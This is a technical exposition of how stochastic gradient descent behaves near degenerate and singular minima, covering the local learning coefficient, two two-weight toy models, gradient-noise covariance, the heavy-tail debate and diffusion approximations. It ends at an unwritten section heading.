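# Where stochastic gradient descent converges in singular loss landscapes, and the role of gradient noise

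## Singular minima, gradient noise and two small example models

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. A network has adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and a loss function measures how badly its outputs fit a set of examples. At each step, SGD draws a small random batch of examples, computes the slope of the loss on that batch, and changes the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces it.

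A large network usually has many parameter settings that fit the training examples equally well but can give quite different answers on new inputs. Since these settings have the same loss, which one training reaches depends on where it starts, how large its steps are, and which examples land in which batch. The effect of the random choice of batches is the hardest to determine. The best-fitting parameters often form a curve or a many-dimensional surface, which can cross itself or flatten out in places. In singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, such places matter far more than their size would suggest. Whether the noise in SGD moves the parameters towards them is a separate question.

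### The update and its noise

Let w be the vector of all parameters, ℓᵢ(w) the loss on example i, and L(w) the average loss over all examples. With learning rate η and batch size B, one step of SGD is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η·g(w(t)), where g(w) = (1/B)·Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w), summed over the batch.

Gradient noise is the difference between the batch gradient and the true one, ξ(w) = g(w) − ∇L(w). When the examples in a batch are independent draws, this noise averages to zero and has covariance matrix Σ(w)/B, where

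Σ(w) = E[(∇ℓᵢ(w) − ∇L(w))·(∇ℓᵢ(w) − ∇L(w))ᵀ].

The diagonal entries of Σ(w) give the variance of the noise in each parameter, and the off-diagonal entries give the covariance of the noise between pairs of parameters. Doubling the batch size halves the variance.

Σ depends on w, which complicates the analysis. If the noise had the same strength everywhere and in every direction, SGD would resemble Langevin dynamics (gradient descent in continuous time with added isotropic Gaussian noise), whose long-run distribution has a simple formula. But real gradient noise is extremely uneven across directions, which *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) lists as a defining feature. The noise also vanishes at any w that fits every example exactly, because every ∇ℓᵢ is zero there. Label noise, meaning randomness in the target values, prevents this because no w fits every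 draw, so the batch gradient can keep fluctuating even at a minimum of L.

### Degenerate minima and singular points

The minimum set is the set of all parameters with the lowest loss in the region under consideration. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss L, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures of L along the principal directions. A minimum is degenerate if at least one eigenvalue is zero, so that the loss is flat to second order in some direction. A singular point is where the minimum set is not a smooth curve or surface, for instance because two branches cross.

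A degenerate minimum need not be a singular point. For example, the loss w1² on the plane with coordinates w1 and w2 has the line w1 = 0 as its minimum set, and its Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0 everywhere. Every point on the line is a degenerate minimum, but none is singular. The same is true of any smooth minimum set of dimension one or more, because the loss is constant along the set and so has zero curvature in that direction. Degenerate minima are therefore common in large networks.

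Statisticians use "singular" more loosely. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) follows the usual convention, in which a model is regular if different parameters always give different distributions and its Fisher information matrix (roughly, the sensitivity of the distribution to small parameter changes) is positive definite everywhere, and singular otherwise. A model can be singular by this definition even if its set of minima is smooth.

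### Model A: a hyperbola or a crossing

Two models with two weights each are enough to show most of what can happen. Model A multiplies its input by one weight and then the other, f(z) = w1·w2·z. The input z is random, with mean zero and variance one. The target is c·z plus label noise of mean zero and variance σ², with a fresh draw every time. Taking half the squared error as the loss, and averaging over inputs and label noise, gives

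L(w) = ½·(w1·w2 − c)² + σ²/2.

The term σ²/2 is a floor that no choice of weights can lower, and the minimum set is the curve w1·w2 = c.

For c = 1 this is a hyperbola with two smooth branches. The Hessian at each point has eigenvalue 0 along the curve and w1² + w2² across it. The curvature across the curve is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), although the network computes the same function at both points. The minima therefore form a level valley floor, and the valley is much narrower in some places than in others.

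For c = 0, the minimum set is the pair of coordinate axes. At a point (a, 0) on the first axis, the curvature in the w2 direction is a², so the valley widens towards the origin. The origin is a singular point, where all second derivatives are zero. Changing only w1 or only w2 from there leaves the loss unchanged, but changing both raises it.

Model A is the smallest deep linear network. Deep linear networks only multiply their input by a chain of weight matrices. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that, in their regression task, a one-layer linear network has a single isolated minimum with no flat direction, while a network with two or more layers computes the same functions but has a minimum set with complicated geometry. Researchers like this family because they can often do exact calculations with it. For example, *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle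 Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) contains a closed formula for the gradient noise covariance with and without label noise.

### Model B: the same crossing with different walls

Model B is f(z) = w1²·w2·z, with the same inputs and a target of zero plus label noise. Its average loss is

L(w) = ½·w1⁴·w2² + σ²/2,

and its minimum set is again the two coordinate axes. Someone who saw only the minimum sets could not tell model B from model A with c = 0. The walls of the valleys differ, though. Stepping off the axis w2 = 0 raises the loss quadratically, as in model A. Stepping off the line w1 = 0 raises it only as the fourth power of the distance, and the Hessian is zero along that whole line. Away from the origin this is once more degeneracy without a singular point, and a stronger degeneracy than anything on the hyperbola.

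### Counting the parameters near a minimum

The Hessian cannot distinguish a fourth power from a sixth, so it is a poor gauge of how flat such places are. Counting parameters works better. Take a small ball around a minimum and measure the volume of the parameters inside it whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. For real-analytic losses (those that agree locally with their own power series) Lau and colleagues state the law, which goes back to the mathematician Sumio Watanabe:

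vol(loss within ε of the minimum) ~ C·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0.

Here C is a positive constant, λ is the local learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. A smaller λ means a more degenerate minimum, with volume that shrinks more slowly as the tolerance decreases. With m = 1, dividing the tolerance by 16 leaves 1/16 of the volume when λ = 1, 1/4 when λ = 1/2 and 1/2 when λ = 1/4.

A loss shaped like an ordinary bowl in d dimensions has λ = d/2. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, uses sums of squares to show how flat directions affect λ. A loss that is a sum of eight squares in ten variables has λ = 8/2 = 4, because each square contributes a half and the two free directions contribute nothing.

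In model A with c = 1, the parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a band around the hyperbola of width about 2·√(2ε)/√(w1² + w2²). The width scales as ε^(1/2) at every point on the curve, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1 throughout. Differences in curvature affect only the constant C.

With c = 0 the same reasoning gives λ = 1/2 and m = 1 on both axes away from the origin. At the origin, put δ = √(2ε) and look at the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1. The condition is |w1·w2| ≤ δ, and the area that satisfies it is

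4·(δ + ∫ δ/x dx from δ to 1) = 4δ·(1 + log(1/δ)).

To leading order this is ε^(1/2)·log(1/ε) times a constant, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) works through nearly the same case. The logarithm appears because the band along each arm of the cross widens toward the origin just fast enough that every halving of the distance to the origin contributes the same area, until the arms merge at a distance of about √δ. The extra volume at a crossing is therefore spread over many scales, with very little of it right at the crossing point.

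For model B, the condition near a point (0, b) with b ≠ 0 becomes |w1| ≤ (2ε/b²)^(1/4), which gives λ = 1/4. Near a point (a, 0) with a ≠ 0, it becomes |w2| ≤ √(2ε)/a², which gives λ = 1/2. The area of the part of the square that satisfies the condition is 8·√δ − 4δ, and √δ scales as ε^(1/4). The origin therefore has λ = 1/4 and m = 1, like the rest of the line w1 = 0.

| Model and place | Hessian eigenvalues | Singular point? | λ | m |
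|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, c = 1, anywhere on the hyperbola | 0 and w1² + w2² | no | 1/2 | 1 |
| A, c = 0, on an axis at distance a from the origin | 0 and a² | no | 1/2 | 1 |
| A, c = 0, origin | 0 and 0 | yes | 1/2 | 2 |
| B, line w1 = 0 without the origin | 0 and 0 | no | 1/4 | 1 |
| B, at (a, 0) with a ≠ 0 | 0 and a⁴ | no | 1/2 | 1 |
| B, origin | 0 and 0 | yes | 1/4 | 1 |

The volumes differ greatly. For δ = 0.001 (ε = 5·10⁻⁷), the area within the tolerance is about 0.000003 for an ordinary bowl ½·(w1² + w2²). It is about 0.03 for the crossing in model A, roughly ten thousand times as much, and about 0.25 for model B, out of a total of 4.

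These numbers follow from a general rule. Suppose that in suitable coordinates u the loss above its minimum is a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)·u₂^(2k₂)·…, and that the change of coordinates multiplies volumes by a factor proportional to |u₁|^h₁·|u₂|^h₂·…. Each coordinate that appears in the product then gives a number (h + 1)/(2k). The smallest of these is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that attain it at the point. Both models with zero target already have this form, with every h equal to zero. Model A gives 1/2 twice, and model B gives 1/4 and 1/2. The bowl w1² + w2² first needs the substitution w1 = u and w2 = u·v, which turns it into u²·(1 + v²) with area factor |u|. This gives λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, as expected for a bowl in two dimensions. Heisuke Hironaka proved that suitable coordinates exist for every real-analytic loss, but finding them for an actual network is usually infeasible.

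Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, ranks points as more degenerate if they have smaller λ, and breaks ties by larger m. The crossing is then the most degenerate point in model A. In model B, all points on the line w1 = 0 tie for most degenerate, so the singular point on that line ranks no higher than its smooth neighbours. The claim that SGD prefers singular points is therefore different from the claim that it prefers small λ.

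Unlike the Hessian, λ and m do not depend on the choice of coordinates. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth change of variables with a smooth inverse leaves both unchanged.

### Where networks get these sets

Rescaling is the simplest source of degeneracy. A ReLU unit leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so multiplying its incoming weights by a positive number s and dividing its outgoing weights by s leaves the output unchanged. Varying s traces out a curve of equivalent parameters, much like a branch of the hyperbola in model A. Murfet finds these symmetries rather dull because they are present nearly everywhere. He is interested in degeneracies that vary from one kind of solution to another.

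Surplus units produce that variation. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) describes how, when a network's function depends on only some of its parameters, the rest can vary freely. For example, a unit's incoming weights can take any value if its outgoing weight is zero. The outgoing weight is likewise free when the incoming weights are all zero, provided the unit outputs zero at zero input. Model A with c = 0 is a network whose only unit is surplus.

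Duplicate units add further branches. If two units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) proves that in a network wider than necessary, the copies of a minimum that arise this way form one connected set. In an accompanying experiment, 50 networks of width 10 learned to imitate a network of width 4. All reached a loss below 10⁻¹⁶, and their final weight vectors fell into groups of replicas.

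Model B appears where solutions with duplicate units meet solutions with a dead unit. Suppose two tanh units, with outgoing weights a1 and a2 and incoming weights u1 and u2, are fitted to a single unit with outgoing weight a and incoming weight u, both nonzero. On one branch of solutions the units are duplicates, with u1 = u2 = u and a1 + a2 = a. On another the second unit is dead, with a1 = a, u1 = u, a2 = 0 and u2 free. The branches cross where a2 = 0 and u2 = u, so the second unit is both a duplicate and dead. Near that crossing, small adjustments to the first unit can cancel every error of lowest order, and a Taylor expansion shows that the remaining error is proportional to a2·(u2 − u)². This becomes w1²·w2 when w1 = u2 − u and w2 = a2.

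There is a serious objection to all this attention to crossings. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) contains a theorem that the set of zero-loss parameters is generically a smooth manifold whose dimension is the number of parameters minus the number of data points, where "generically" allows an arbitrarily small change to the data. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, proves a similar result and concludes that standard training will almost never run into a singularity. Model A bears this out. With one training example (z, y) the zero-loss set is w1·w2 = y/z, which is a smooth hyperbola unless y happens to be exactly zero. (Musat counts a point as singular when the derivative of the network's outputs with respect to the weights loses rank. By that criterion the whole line w1 = 0 in model B is singular, even though it is straight.)

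The theorems are correct, but they apply only to a smooth network and a finite data set that it can fit exactly. Singular learning theory concerns the population loss, the average over all possible data. There the exceptional case arises whenever the true function needs fewer units than the network has, because the surplus units produce crossings. A small perturbation of the data also changes the landscape little at the scale on which a noisy process moves. For c = 0.01 the minimum set of model A is smooth, yet its two branches pass within 0.14 of the origin. The loss at the origin is only 0.00005 above the minimum, so at any looser tolerance the low-loss region is still a cross.

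### From volume to generalisation

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all parameter settings, called the posterior, and updates it as data arrive. A region's weight in the posterior depends on its volume and on how well its parameters fit the data. Among regions that fit equally well, the weight falls roughly as n^(−λ), where n is the number of examples, so the region with the smallest λ eventually has the most weight. Larsson notes that if the loss is real-analytic and the model can represent the truth, the posterior concentrates around the most degenerate parameters, which also minimise the Bayesian generalisation error (the expected error on new data) for large n.

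Even here, a small λ does not mean that a function is simple in any absolute sense. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one weight w between 0 and 1 that outputs w⁸·f₁ + (1 − w⁸)·f₂, where f₁ is a very simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. λ is 1/2 if the true function is f₁ and 1/16 if it is f₂. The model is biased towards the lookup table because its parametrisation happens to give the table the smaller λ.

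For SGD, the argument has a gap at the first step, because SGD follows one path and does not weigh regions by their volume. Model B shows how much the outcomes can differ. Without noise, and as the step size goes to zero, the weights move straight down the gradient of L, and w1² − 2·w2² stays constant along the path. Runs that start with w1² greater than 2·w2² therefore end on the axis w2 = 0, where λ = 1/2, while those that start with w1² smaller than 2·w2² approach the line w1 = 0, where λ = 1/4. If the starting points are spread evenly over all directions, about 61 per cent of runs approach the more degenerate line, w1 = 0. The share of the Bayesian posterior on that line tends to 100 per cent as data accumulate.

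Gradient noise might close this gap, but nobody has a general proof that it does. Larsson sees little a priori reason to expect SGD to be biased towards singular solutions, though he points to growing empirical evidence that it is. Lau and colleagues suspect that λ also governs SGD's bias, but they claim rigour only for the Bayesian case. Levine calls the matter a central open question. In model B, noise can close the gap only if σ is nonzero. With σ = 0, the gradient of every example is zero on both axes, so a run that has reached the less degenerate axis stays there.

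## What mini-batch noise looks like near a minimum

After a run reaches the minimum set, its behavior depends on how much noise remains there and in which directions it acts. Both follow from Σ(w), the covariance of the single-example gradients. For squared loss, a short calculation gives Σ(w).

### The covariance for squared loss

Let r be the residual of an example, meaning the network's output minus the target. With loss ½·r², the example's gradient is r·∇f, where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The covariance is therefore

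Σ(w) = E[r²·∇f·∇fᵀ] − ∇L·∇Lᵀ,

and the last term vanishes at a minimum of L.

Suppose the targets are the outputs of some ideal network plus label noise of variance σ² that does not depend on the input, and suppose w reproduces the ideal network. The residual is then the label noise with its sign reversed. It is independent of ∇f, so the average splits into a product, and the gradient noise of a batch of size B has covariance

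Σ/B = (σ²/B)·E[∇f·∇fᵀ].

Differentiating the loss twice gives the Hessian,

H = E[∇f·∇fᵀ] + E[r·∇²f].

Its second term is zero here because the label noise averages to zero at every input. So Σ = σ²·H, which means the noise is proportional to the curvature in every direction.

Without label noise, the covariance shrinks as SGD approaches such a minimum and is zero there. If the squared length of ∇f never exceeds M, the variances in all directions add up to at most 2·M·L/B, so their sum shrinks at least as fast as the loss.

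With label noise, the gradient noise along a unit vector u has variance σ²·uᵀHu/B. It is large in directions where the loss curves steeply and zero in directions where the loss is flat to second order. A small step in a flat direction leaves the model's output unchanged to first order for every input, so no example's gradient has a component in that direction, whatever its label. Langevin noise has the same variance in flat directions as in steep ones. The mini-batch noise in flat directions is exactly zero only on the minimum set. At a small distance from the set, there is usually some noise in these directions, with a standard deviation proportional to that distance.

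Any w that fits every example exactly is a fixed point of SGD, whatever the step size and batch size, and this is how vanishing noise can trap a run. (A fixed point need not attract nearby runs. If the valley is too narrow for the step size, they overshoot it.)

Label noise keeps the gradient noise from vanishing only if it is fresh at every step. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* distinguishes this case from a data set whose labels were corrupted only once. A large enough network can fit those corrupted labels too, and its gradient noise then vanishes as it would on clean data.

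### Both cases in model A

In model A the residual is q·z − e, where q = w1·w2 − c is the error in the product of the weights and e is the label noise. The output gradient is ∇f = z·v with v = (w2, w1). The covariance at any w, on the minimum set or off it, is exactly

Σ(w) = (σ² + s·q²)·v·vᵀ,

where s is the variance of z², which is 2 for Gaussian inputs. The vector v is perpendicular to the curve of constant w1·w2 through w, so every batch gradient points straight across the valley.

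With label noise, setting q = 0 gives Σ = σ²·v·vᵀ, which is σ² times the Hessian. For c = 1, the variance across the valley is 2σ²/B at (1, 1) and about 100σ²/B at (10, 0.1), while the variance along the hyperbola is zero at both points.

Without label noise, Σ = s·q²·v·vᵀ, which equals s·∇L·∇Lᵀ because ∇L = q·v. With one Gaussian example per batch, the standard deviation of the noise is therefore √2 times the length of the true gradient. Both are zero on the hyperbola, so every point on it is a fixed point of SGD.

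Label noise keeps SGD moving only where the output changes to first order in the weights. When c = 0, the gradient noise at (a, 0) has variance σ²a²/B in the w2 direction and zero in the w1 direction. It weakens towards the origin, where v is zero, so the crossing is a fixed point even with label noise. In Model B, ∇f = z·(2·w1·w2, w1²), which is zero on the whole line w1 = 0. Label noise therefore produces no gradient noise anywhere on this more degenerate line, although it still produces a variance of σ²a⁴/B at (a, 0) on the other axis.

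### When noise follows curvature

The rule Σ = σ²·H holds only when the squared residuals are nearly independent of the output gradients and the model is close enough to the truth for E[r·∇²f] to be negligible.

A linear model with two weights is enough to break the first condition. Let half the examples involve only w1 and the other half only w2, with inputs of size one, so that the curvature is ½ in both directions. If only the first half has noisy labels, the noise variance for a single example is σ²/2 in the w1 direction and zero in the w2 direction. To break the second condition, take model A with c = 1 at the origin, where the network outputs zero for every input and fits badly. The gradient noise there is zero, yet the Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and −1. (The origin is then a saddle point, not a minimum.)

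Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. For this loss, theorists have often argued that Σ equals the Fisher information matrix near convergence, and that the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian. The second equality holds if the network's probabilities match the true distribution of labels. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, object that training labels are fixed, so a match would require probability one for every correct label. A softmax classifier reaches that only as its weights go to infinity. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* adds that the empirical Fisher matrix, which uses the training labels, is often a poor substitute for the true one.

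Zhang and colleagues also object that H and Σ have different units. Multiplying the loss by ten multiplies H by ten but Σ by a hundred, so no universal constant can relate them. This objection doesn't invalidate the squared-loss derivation, because its factor σ² has the units of the loss. But it does mean that a factor found for one loss and data set need not apply to another.

### Measurements on trained networks

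Zhang and colleagues measured both matrices in small image classifiers trained with plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.1. The classifiers were multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs, stacks of fully connected layers) and convolutional networks (CNNs). They were trained on three, six or all ten classes of MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Training continued until training accuracy reached 100 per cent with cross-entropy loss, or exceeded 95 per cent with squared error. In each network, the researchers examined a single fully connected layer of about 2,500 weights.

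The noise variance along each eigenvector of the Hessian was plotted against the curvature in that direction. On logarithmic axes the points lay close to a straight line, so the variance grows as a power γ of the curvature. The simple proportional rule predicts γ = 1.

| Data and network | γ, squared error | γ, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, MLP | 0.96–1.07 | 1.14–1.22 |
| MNIST, CNN | 0.98–1.03 | 1.31–1.38 |
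| CIFAR-10, MLP | 1.00–1.12 | 1.27–1.51 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 1.00–1.04 | 1.08–1.10 |

The ranges cover the three choices of class count, each averaged over four runs. For squared error, the noise variance in a direction is approximately proportional to the curvature. For cross-entropy, it rises faster than the curvature, so at γ = 1.5 a direction with 100 times the curvature has 1,000 times the noise variance.

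Their explanation uses the Hessian h of the loss on a single example. Take two batches and pair each example in the first with a similar example of the same class in the second. The paired examples give the layer slightly different inputs. Let Δw be the small change in the layer's weights that would have the same effect on its output as this difference. The difference between the two examples' gradients is then approximately h·Δw. If Δw is about equally strong in all directions, averaging the squared gradient differences gives a noise covariance proportional to E[h²]. The ordinary Hessian is E[h], so examples with unusually high curvature contribute proportionally more to the noise than to the Hessian.

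This also limits the exponent. If the eigenvalues of every h lie between zero and some maximum, the noise variance in an eigendirection is at least a constant times the squared curvature and at most a constant times the curvature. A power law that continues down to very small curvatures must then have γ between 1 and 2. The measured γ of 0.96, with a spread of only 0.01 between runs, is slightly below 1. This is consistent with the bound because the fit covers a finite range of curvatures and the derivation involves several approximations.

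To find out why the two losses differ, Zhang and colleagues numerically altered the single-example Hessians. One large eigenvalue dominates each Hessian, and shrinking all the others by several orders of magnitude hardly changed the results. They then replaced the large eigenvalues with their average, which had almost no effect for squared error but moved the exponent towards 1 for cross-entropy. Under cross-entropy, then, the examples with the highest curvature also tend to have that curvature along the steepest directions of the average loss, though it is not yet known why.

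The main directions of the noise aligned well, but not perfectly, with the Hessian's eigendirections. In a CNN trained on CIFAR-10, the average correlation between the noise in different Hessian eigendirections was about 0.07, against about 0.2 after a random rotation of the covariance. A more standard measure, the size of ΣH − HΣ, was sometimes worse than for a random rotation. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the heavy weight the measure gives a few very steep directions.

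These results have two gaps for singular minima. The fits use the steepest few hundred to 1,500 directions and leave out the nearly flat ones, which determine the local learning coefficient. The derivation also pairs examples with the same label, so it covers noise from variation among inputs but not label noise. At (a, 0) in model A with c = 0 and label noise, E[h²] along the axis is σ², but the true gradient noise along it is zero. There is also no single exponent for a whole network. In a deeper MLP, γ fell from layer to layer towards the output, and pooling the layers need not give a straight line.

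A second line of evidence comes from diffusion models, which generate images by learning to reverse a process that gradually turns data into noise. Ding, Quan and Tu (2026), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models*, study a quantity S for each path of that process: the logarithm of the path's probability divided by the probability of the reversed path under the trained model. They prove a fluctuation theorem, which in suitable units is

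E[exp(−S)] = 1,

and they show that the average of S is proportional to the training loss. As a corollary they derive a positive relation between the strength of SGD noise and the curvature of the loss, whatever the architecture, and they report numerical support for it.

A short expansion makes the connection plausible. When S is small, the theorem implies that its mean is about half its variance. In a perfectly trained model, S is zero on every path. After a small displacement δ of the parameters, the mean is about ½·δᵀHδ and the variance about δᵀΣδ, where H is the Hessian of the average of S and Σ is the covariance of the gradient of S. H and Σ must therefore agree. This is the same Fisher argument as before, and it still needs a model close to the truth. It does not give exact equality for real training, whose gradients are not simply gradients of S. Tu is an author of both papers, so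 their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two unconnected groups would be.

### The dispute over heavy tails

A covariance matrix describes the noise fully only if the noise is Gaussian, and it exists only if the variance is finite. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019), in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks*, disputed both assumptions. They proposed that each component of the noise follows an α-stable distribution, which is Gaussian at α = 2. For α below 2, the density falls off as 1/|x|^(α+1), so the variance is infinite and SGD occasionally makes very large jumps.

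They estimated α in fully connected and convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and it was far below 2 in every case. It was 1.1 to 1.2 for the fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 to 1.1 for the wider convolutional ones. Larger batches, which should bring the noise closer to a Gaussian, hardly changed α.

A sum of K independent α-stable numbers is typically K^(1/α) times as large as one of them, so the estimator finds α by adding the numbers in groups and comparing the sizes of the sums with those of the individual numbers. At each checkpoint, Şimşekli and colleagues computed the noise vectors of all batches and put all their components in one list. That list mixes components with very different variances, which lowers the estimate even when each component is Gaussian. For example, if half the numbers are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, half are Gaussian with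 standard deviation 0.001, and the two kinds are evenly mixed in groups of 10,000, the estimator returns about 1.2. Correlations also lower the estimate, which is 1 if all the numbers in a group are equal. Larger batches shrink all the components together without changing their ratios or correlations, so the estimate could stay low while each component became more Gaussian.

*Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (2021) disputes the estimator's assumption that the noise follows an α-stable distribution. Under that assumption, any estimate of α below 2 implies infinite variance. But with a finite data set and fixed weights, the batch gradient takes only finitely many values, so its variance must be finite. In the paper's measurements on AlexNet, an early convolutional network, all but a small part of the noise passed the Shapiro–Wilk test for normality.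 Passing means only that the test detected no departure from normality, but the result is still hard to reconcile with α near 1 throughout the network. A later version of the work by Şimşekli's group, *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), does test whether gradients follow a symmetric α-stable law.

The weights can also develop heavy tails when the gradient noise has none. *The Heavy-Tail Phenomenon in SGD* (2020) shows this for linear regression with Gaussian data, where the step size and batch size determine how heavy the tails are. With one weight and one example per batch, each step multiplies the error in the weight by 1 − η·z², where η is the step size and z is the example's input, and adds a little label noise. An unusually large z makes the factor's magnitude greater than one, and a run of such factors moves the weight far from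 the minimum. For η above 2/3, the long-run variance of the weight is infinite, although the gradient noise at any fixed weight has finite variance. A histogram collected along a training run therefore cannot establish how the noise is distributed at a given point. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids this problem by holding the weights fixed and recording, for each batch, the length of the difference between the batch gradient and the full gradient.

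The best recent evidence for the heavy-tail view comes from language models. *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) reports heavy-tailed gradient noise in nanoGPT, a small language model trained on web text. It estimates the tail index with the method of Şimşekli and colleagues, so the estimate is open to the same doubts. The noise also grew in proportion to the gradient, as it does in model A without label noise. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* describes the debate as still active and cites work that attributes heavy-tailed gradients in language models to the data rather than to SGD, because a few words are very common and most are rare.

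On this evidence, gradient noise often has heavier tails than a Gaussian, but infinite variance is at best an idealisation. The jump theory also does not yet cover degenerate minima, because the results that Şimşekli and colleagues use assume positive curvature at every minimum. They list the extension to minima with flat directions as an open problem.

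## Modelling SGD as a diffusion, and where the model fails

If gradient noise has finite variance, many small SGD steps together approximate Brownian motion with drift. This approximation replaces the update rule with a differential equation, and most claims that SGD settles into a long-run distribution depend on it. It works well for small steps around an ordinary minimum, but singular minima violate several of the conditions behind its best-known results.

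### From steps to a differential equation

One SGD step changes the weights by −η·∇L(w) − η·ξ(w), where the noise ξ has mean zero and covariance Σ(w)/B. If ξ is Gaussian, it has the same distribution as Σ(w)^(1/2)·Z/√B, where Z is a vector with independent standard Gaussian entries and Σ(w)^(1/2) is the matrix square root of Σ(w).

Now measure time as t = η × (number of steps), so that one step takes time η. During that time a standard Brownian motion U(t) moves by √η·Z. Since η·Z = √η·(√η·Z), the random part of the step is √(η/B)·Σ^(1/2) times a Brownian increment. Treating the steps as continuous gives the stochastic differential equation (SDE)

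dw = −∇L(w)·dt + √(η/B)·Σ(w)^(1/2)·dU.

The learning rate η and batch size B enter the SDE only through the ratio η/B. The derivation lets the time step shrink to zero but keeps η in the noise term, so the SDE is better understood as a separate approximation for each value of η than as a true limit of SGD. As η goes to zero with B fixed, the noise disappears, leaving only gradient descent in continuous time.

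Because single paths are random, it helps to follow the density p(w, t) of the weights over many runs. This density obeys the Fokker–Planck equation

∂p/∂t = ∇·(p·∇L) + (η/2B)·∂ᵢ∂ⱼ(Σᵢⱼ·p), summed over i and j.

The first term carries the density downhill and the second spreads it out. Since runs neither appear nor vanish, the equation also has the form ∂p/∂t = −∇·J, where J is the probability current, the net flow of runs through each point:

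Jᵢ = −p·∂ᵢL − (η/2B)·∂ⱼ(Σᵢⱼ·p), summed over j.

A density is stationary when it no longer changes. This requires ∇·J = 0, which means that as many runs enter each region as leave it.

### What the approximation guarantees

Theorists usually ask for a "weak" approximation, in which averages over many runs agree but individual paths need not. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) defines the SDE as having order α if, for every test function of at most polynomial growth, the function's averages under SGD and the SDE differ by at most C·η^α at every step up to a fixed time. The constant C must not depend on η. *On the diffusion approximation of nonconvex stochastic gradient descent* (2017) proves bounds of order η or η², depending on the SDE, for up to T/η steps with T fixed.

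The Gaussian assumption matters less than it seems to. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (Ignashin, Radovskaya et al., 2026) shows that, up to order η², the change in p during one step depends only on the mean and covariance of the batch gradient. Skewness and heavier tails affect the change only at order η³ and higher, provided the relevant moments are finite.

The time limit is more serious. With T = 10 and η = 0.01, the guarantee covers 1,000 steps. An effect whose strength is proportional to η takes a time of order 1/η to build up, which exceeds any fixed T once η is small enough. *Uniform-in-Time Weak Error Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent Algorithms via Diffusion Approximation* (2019) extends the guarantee to unlimited time, but only for strongly convex losses, which curve upwards in every direction and so can't have a set of minima with flat directions.

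### The spread around an ordinary minimum

Take a single weight x with loss ½·h·x² and gradient noise of variance s²/B. One SGD step turns x into (1 − ηh)·x − η·ξ, so the variance V of x over many runs becomes (1 − ηh)²·V + η²s²/B. It stops changing at

V = ηs²/(Bh·(2 − ηh)).

For the same loss, the SDE is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a Brownian motion with a linear pull towards the origin. Its variance obeys dV/dt = −2hV + ηs²/B, which settles at

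V = ηs²/(2Bh).

With s² = 1, B = 10 and h = 1, the two formulas give:

| Learning rate η | V in the diffusion | V in discrete SGD | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.000503 | 1.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00526 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 1.9 | 0.095 | 1.9 | 20 |

At ηh = 1, each step cancels the old position and leaves only fresh noise. Above that value the weight overshoots the minimum, and at ηh = 2 the overshoot no longer shrinks, so the variance has no finite limit. The diffusion model has no such threshold. In *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020) derived the discrete result for any number of parameters, with and without momentum, and found that it matched experiments much better than the continuous theory. The result requires the noise to have finite covariance, but the noise need not be Gaussian.

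A more refined SDE doesn't necessarily help. *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses a second-order equation whose drift contains the extra term −½η·L″·L′. For the quadratic loss, this equation gives V = ηs²/(Bh·(2 + ηh)), or 0.00476 at η = 0.1, which is further from the true 0.00526 than the simple diffusion's 0.005. The extra term improves the prediction for the mean position, and the equation is still second-order accurate because its error in V shrinks as η². But V shrinks as η, so the relative error shrinks only as η.

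With label noise, s² = σ²h at a minimum where the model matches the truth, so the diffusion's variance is ησ²/(2B) and no longer depends on curvature. In model A with c = 1 and a small learning rate, the weights therefore wander equally far across the valley at (1, 1) and at (10, 0.1). The curvature h is about 50 times higher at the second point, and so is the average loss above the minimum, ½·h·V. In discrete SGD the variance is ησ²/(B·(2 − ηh)), which is slightly larger in steep directions than in shallow ones.

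### SGD as approximate Bayesian inference

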